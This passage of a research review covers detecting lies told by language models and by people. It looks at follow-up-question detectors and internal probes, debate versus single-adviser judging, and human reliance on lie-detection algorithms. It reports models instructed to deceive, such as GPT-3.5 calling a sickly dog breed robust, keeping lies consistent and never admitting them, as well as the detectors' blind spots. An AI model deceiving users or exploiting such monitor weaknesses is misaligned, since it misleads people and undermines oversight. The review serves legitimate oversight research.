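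Nobody told the model to lie in these roles, so its lies in them are the closest to those an ordinary customer might meet. In one, GPT-3.5 played a pet-shop salesperson who had to sell a sickly breed of dog, and it told the buyer that the breed was known for robust health. A d′ of 1.0 is about four times the average for people judging each other. The method failed on sycophantic answers, where honest replies scored as slightly more suspicious than false ones. It improved to 0.74 when the researchers used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of the replies themselves.

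The detector could also separate lies from errors. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still rated a lie as unlikely. It seems to detect whether the model is set to go on lying. Its verdicts correlated between 0.84 and 0.96 with how often the model lied in later replies. It therefore raised false alarms about models that had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so, and it missed lies by models that were then told to be truthful.

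Someone who only reads the statement has none of these replies, and someone who could ask the questions would still struggle. No single reply reveals much, and the weights given to the replies come from too many examples for anyone to remember. Most chatbot users ask questions one after another in the same conversation, which Pacchiardi and colleagues didn't test. Asking "Did you just lie?" was useless, because GPT-3.5 never admitted lying. The model also gave answers consistent with its lies to more than 80% of follow-up questions about them.

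The detector sometimes found a difference where a person would see none. The researchers followed a lie with one of two instructions, both telling the model to drop its earlier orders and answer truthfully. The detector put the chance of further lying at 76% after one and 17% after the other. The model actually lied 28% of the time after one and 1% after the other, although the paper attaches the higher rate to the wrong instruction, presumably by mistake.

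Many newer detectors are probes, classifiers that read a model's internal activity without asking it anything. In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues tested eight of them on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many probes failed, especially when true and false answers followed the same role-play instruction, so the instruction couldn't give the answer away. Each of the eight also failed at least one of three tests that set truth against something that usually goes with it. In one of these tests, the model was told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, came in round brackets and the wrong one, 11, in square brackets, so a probe that had learned to recognize obedience would pick the wrong answer. The researchers' new probe passed all three tests, but they describe current lie detection as far from reliable.

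The unrelated questions were not put through these tests, but the false alarms about models that had been told to lie but had not lied suggest that this method might have a similar weakness.

### One adviser or two opponents

Debate gives a judge more text to go on without needing a classifier. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two models argue for opposite answers while a person judges, on the theory that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and the judge doesn't know which. A model defending the wrong answer is saying false things because it was instructed to. Many of these are probably lies, since the model has access to the evidence, but the experiments measure whether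 the judge's final answer is right, not whether the model is sincere.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges questions about science fiction stories the judges hadn't read. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The advisers and debaters had the whole story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Some of these advisers and debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, and others were copies of GPT-4.

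Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions with GPT-4 Turbo as both the adviser and the debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, replaced the stories with 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and 34 who doubted it, and GPT-4o wrote the arguments.

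| Experiment | Who argued | Judges alone | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |

Michael and colleagues didn't test judges alone, so the 50% is an estimate. Before the arguments started, judges rated the two answers as nearly equally likely in 91% of the debates. Rahman and colleagues' figures for judges alone come from the answers judges gave before talking to the models.

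The second row is a null result, since a difference of two points in samples of 76 and 87 sessions is too small to show an effect. Khan and colleagues cite two earlier studies, published in 2022 by Parrish and others, in which one or two turns of debate between people also didn't help readers answer hard comprehension questions.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much per round as the human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted was material it had already shown. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges who questioned a single GPT-4 adviser accepted its answer 74% of the time when it argued for the right one and 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, a d′ of about 1.8. Human advisers who defended a wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges did better when GPT-4 was dishonest because a badly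 told lie is a strong signal, whereas an honest adviser can never fully remove doubt.

The judges were usually right, but their accuracy is less impressive because they were too confident when they were wrong. Michael and colleagues scored them on the probability they gave to the right answer, with a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who said 50–50 at the start and stopped would have scored −1. After talking to GPT-4, judges did worse than that on average, scoring −1.16 with one adviser and −1.20 with two debaters.

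Models argued better by the time of Khan and colleagues' experiment, and debate clearly beat the single adviser. The researchers also varied how persuasive the speakers were, using other models as judges. Those judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when single advisers were. Extra skill helps an unopposed adviser most when it is defending a wrong answer, and training models on human approval carries the same danger.

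### Why a second speaker helps

In Khan and colleagues' study, some judges could comment and ask questions after each round of a debate, while others only read the finished transcript. Both groups were equally accurate, so reading was enough as long as judges had both sides to read. The result surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions should be able to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

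Part of debate's advantage comes from having two speakers to compare. A judge who is right 78% of the time about a single adviser, and leans neither way, has a d′ of about 1.54. If the same judge had to pick the honest one out of two such speakers, he should be right about 86% of the time, even if neither speaker answered the other. Khan and colleagues' judges reached 88%. For Michael and colleagues' human debaters, the same calculation predicts 82%, and the judges reached 84%. The calculation is rough because it assumes that a debater reveals as much as an adviser who has twice as many words. By this estimate, only a couple of percentage points must have come from debaters exposing each other's lies.

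A second speaker isn't always enough for people to tell which one is lying. The calculation predicts 88% accuracy for judges of the GPT-4 debaters, but they reached 78%. Players of *RogueAI*, who also had an honest and a deceptive model to compare, did only slightly better than chance.

Verified quotations probably explain much of the success with the stories. When Khan and colleagues removed them and left only the arguments, a model acting as judge became less accurate. When they left only the quotations, it became much more accurate than it was with both, so the debaters' arguments were helping the wrong side. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge couldn't find out. So the judges in these experiments weren't strictly relying on text alone, because software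 had already checked the quotations for them.

The COVID-19 claims were harder. Judges who talked to one adviser ended up slightly less accurate than they started, because the adviser won over about the same share of them whether it was right or wrong. In the 218 sessions where the adviser was right, the share of judges who agreed with it rose from 62% before the conversation to 84% after. In the 230 where it was wrong, the share rose from 39% to 63%. The judges' d′ for telling a right adviser from a wrong one went from 0.58, which reflects what they already knew about COVID-19, to 0.67 after a conversation of about 11 minutes.

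Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points, but three answers in ten were still wrong. It was better than a single adviser mainly for people with mainstream views, who were 71% accurate after a debate and 56% accurate after talking to one adviser. Among skeptics, the gap was under 5 points and could have been due to chance. Debate also made people's confidence more accurate. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after one adviser. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

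*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied when people resist a single model arguing for a falsehood. When people started out unsure, models were as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths. Falsehoods were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. Only 21% of initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of initial answers were both confident and right.

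### What people do with a lie detector's verdict

A judge can also read an algorithm's verdict alongside the suspicious text. The experiments on this used lies written by people, who had usually been told to lie.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the weekend. They trained a language model on the statements, and it classified 67% of them correctly. It caught 81% of the lies but also called 47% of the true statements lies. Then 2,040 other people each judged one statement, knowing that half were lies. Judges earned 50p for a correct verdict, and they knew that an accusation could cost the author a bonus.

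| | Called the statement a lie | Right |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% | 46% |
| Algorithm's verdict shown to everyone | 30% | 56% |
| Algorithm's verdict available for 5p | 32% | 51% |

Only 31% of the people who could buy the algorithm's verdict did so, compared with about half who clicked the optional verification button in the health-assistant experiment. Buyers followed 85% of the algorithm's accusations of lying and 94% of its verdicts of truth. People who saw the verdict without asking for it followed 87% of the verdicts of truth but only 40% of the accusations. Buyers were right 58% of the time, and would have done even better by always following the algorithm.

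People who bought the algorithm's verdict weren't more suspicious to begin with. In another group, people could ask for the verdict, but the researchers withheld it and refunded the money. Those who had asked accused the author 28% of the time, compared with 21% of the time for those who hadn't, a gap that could be due to chance. People were more likely to ask if they thought the algorithm was better than the average person, or better than themselves. How guilty they would feel about a false accusation made no difference to whether they asked.

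When people refuse to follow a detector's accusations, they can lose much of its accuracy. In a December 2025 preprint, Loconte and colleagues gave some participants a fictitious detector that was right 89% of the time and others one that was right 54% of the time. The better detector alone had an AUC of 0.90, but people who saw its verdicts reached only 0.76, so their corrections made the result worse. People who saw the poor detector's verdicts reached 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the detector alone, so they added almost nothing. In an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe, accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust an algorithm that was 69% accurate.

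Their main finding, that people depart further from confident accusations, may have another explanation. The detector and the participants both answered on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and participants' sliders started in the middle. Anyone who barely moved the slider would therefore end up further from a confident verdict than from a hesitant one. The researchers also assigned confidence at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one, and people lost nothing by ignoring the confidence. But neither point explains why people resisted accusations more than verdicts of truth. With the better detector, their answers were on average 17 points closer to "true" than its verdict when it said "lie", but only 3 points closer to "lie" when it said "true".

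Poor advice does harm when people can't tell how poor it is. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and two are lying. GPT-4 picked the real one in 56% of 132 transcripts, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Some of its success might come from general knowledge, since each transcript included a statement of facts about the real person.

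The researchers sorted GPT-4's guesses to create advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Participants made their own guess, saw the adviser's, and could switch. The 60% adviser improved their results whether or not they knew how accurate it was. With the 20% adviser, they did worse than they had alone, unless they knew its accuracy and so relied on it less. Participants had expected the adviser to be better than it was. A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes wouldn't have shown them that the 20% adviser was worse than guessing.

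GPT-4 did better than the language models that called most argumentative texts honest, but it was still far from a reliable judge. It was also judging conversations in which panelists had questioned the liars, which give a judge more information than a single statement does.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people treat verdicts on a chatbot's lies in the same way. They might follow accusations more readily, since the Diplomacy players accused Cicero more freely than they accused each other. The algorithms in these experiments would probably be no use for detecting a chatbot's lies, though, because they learned from lies that people wrote.
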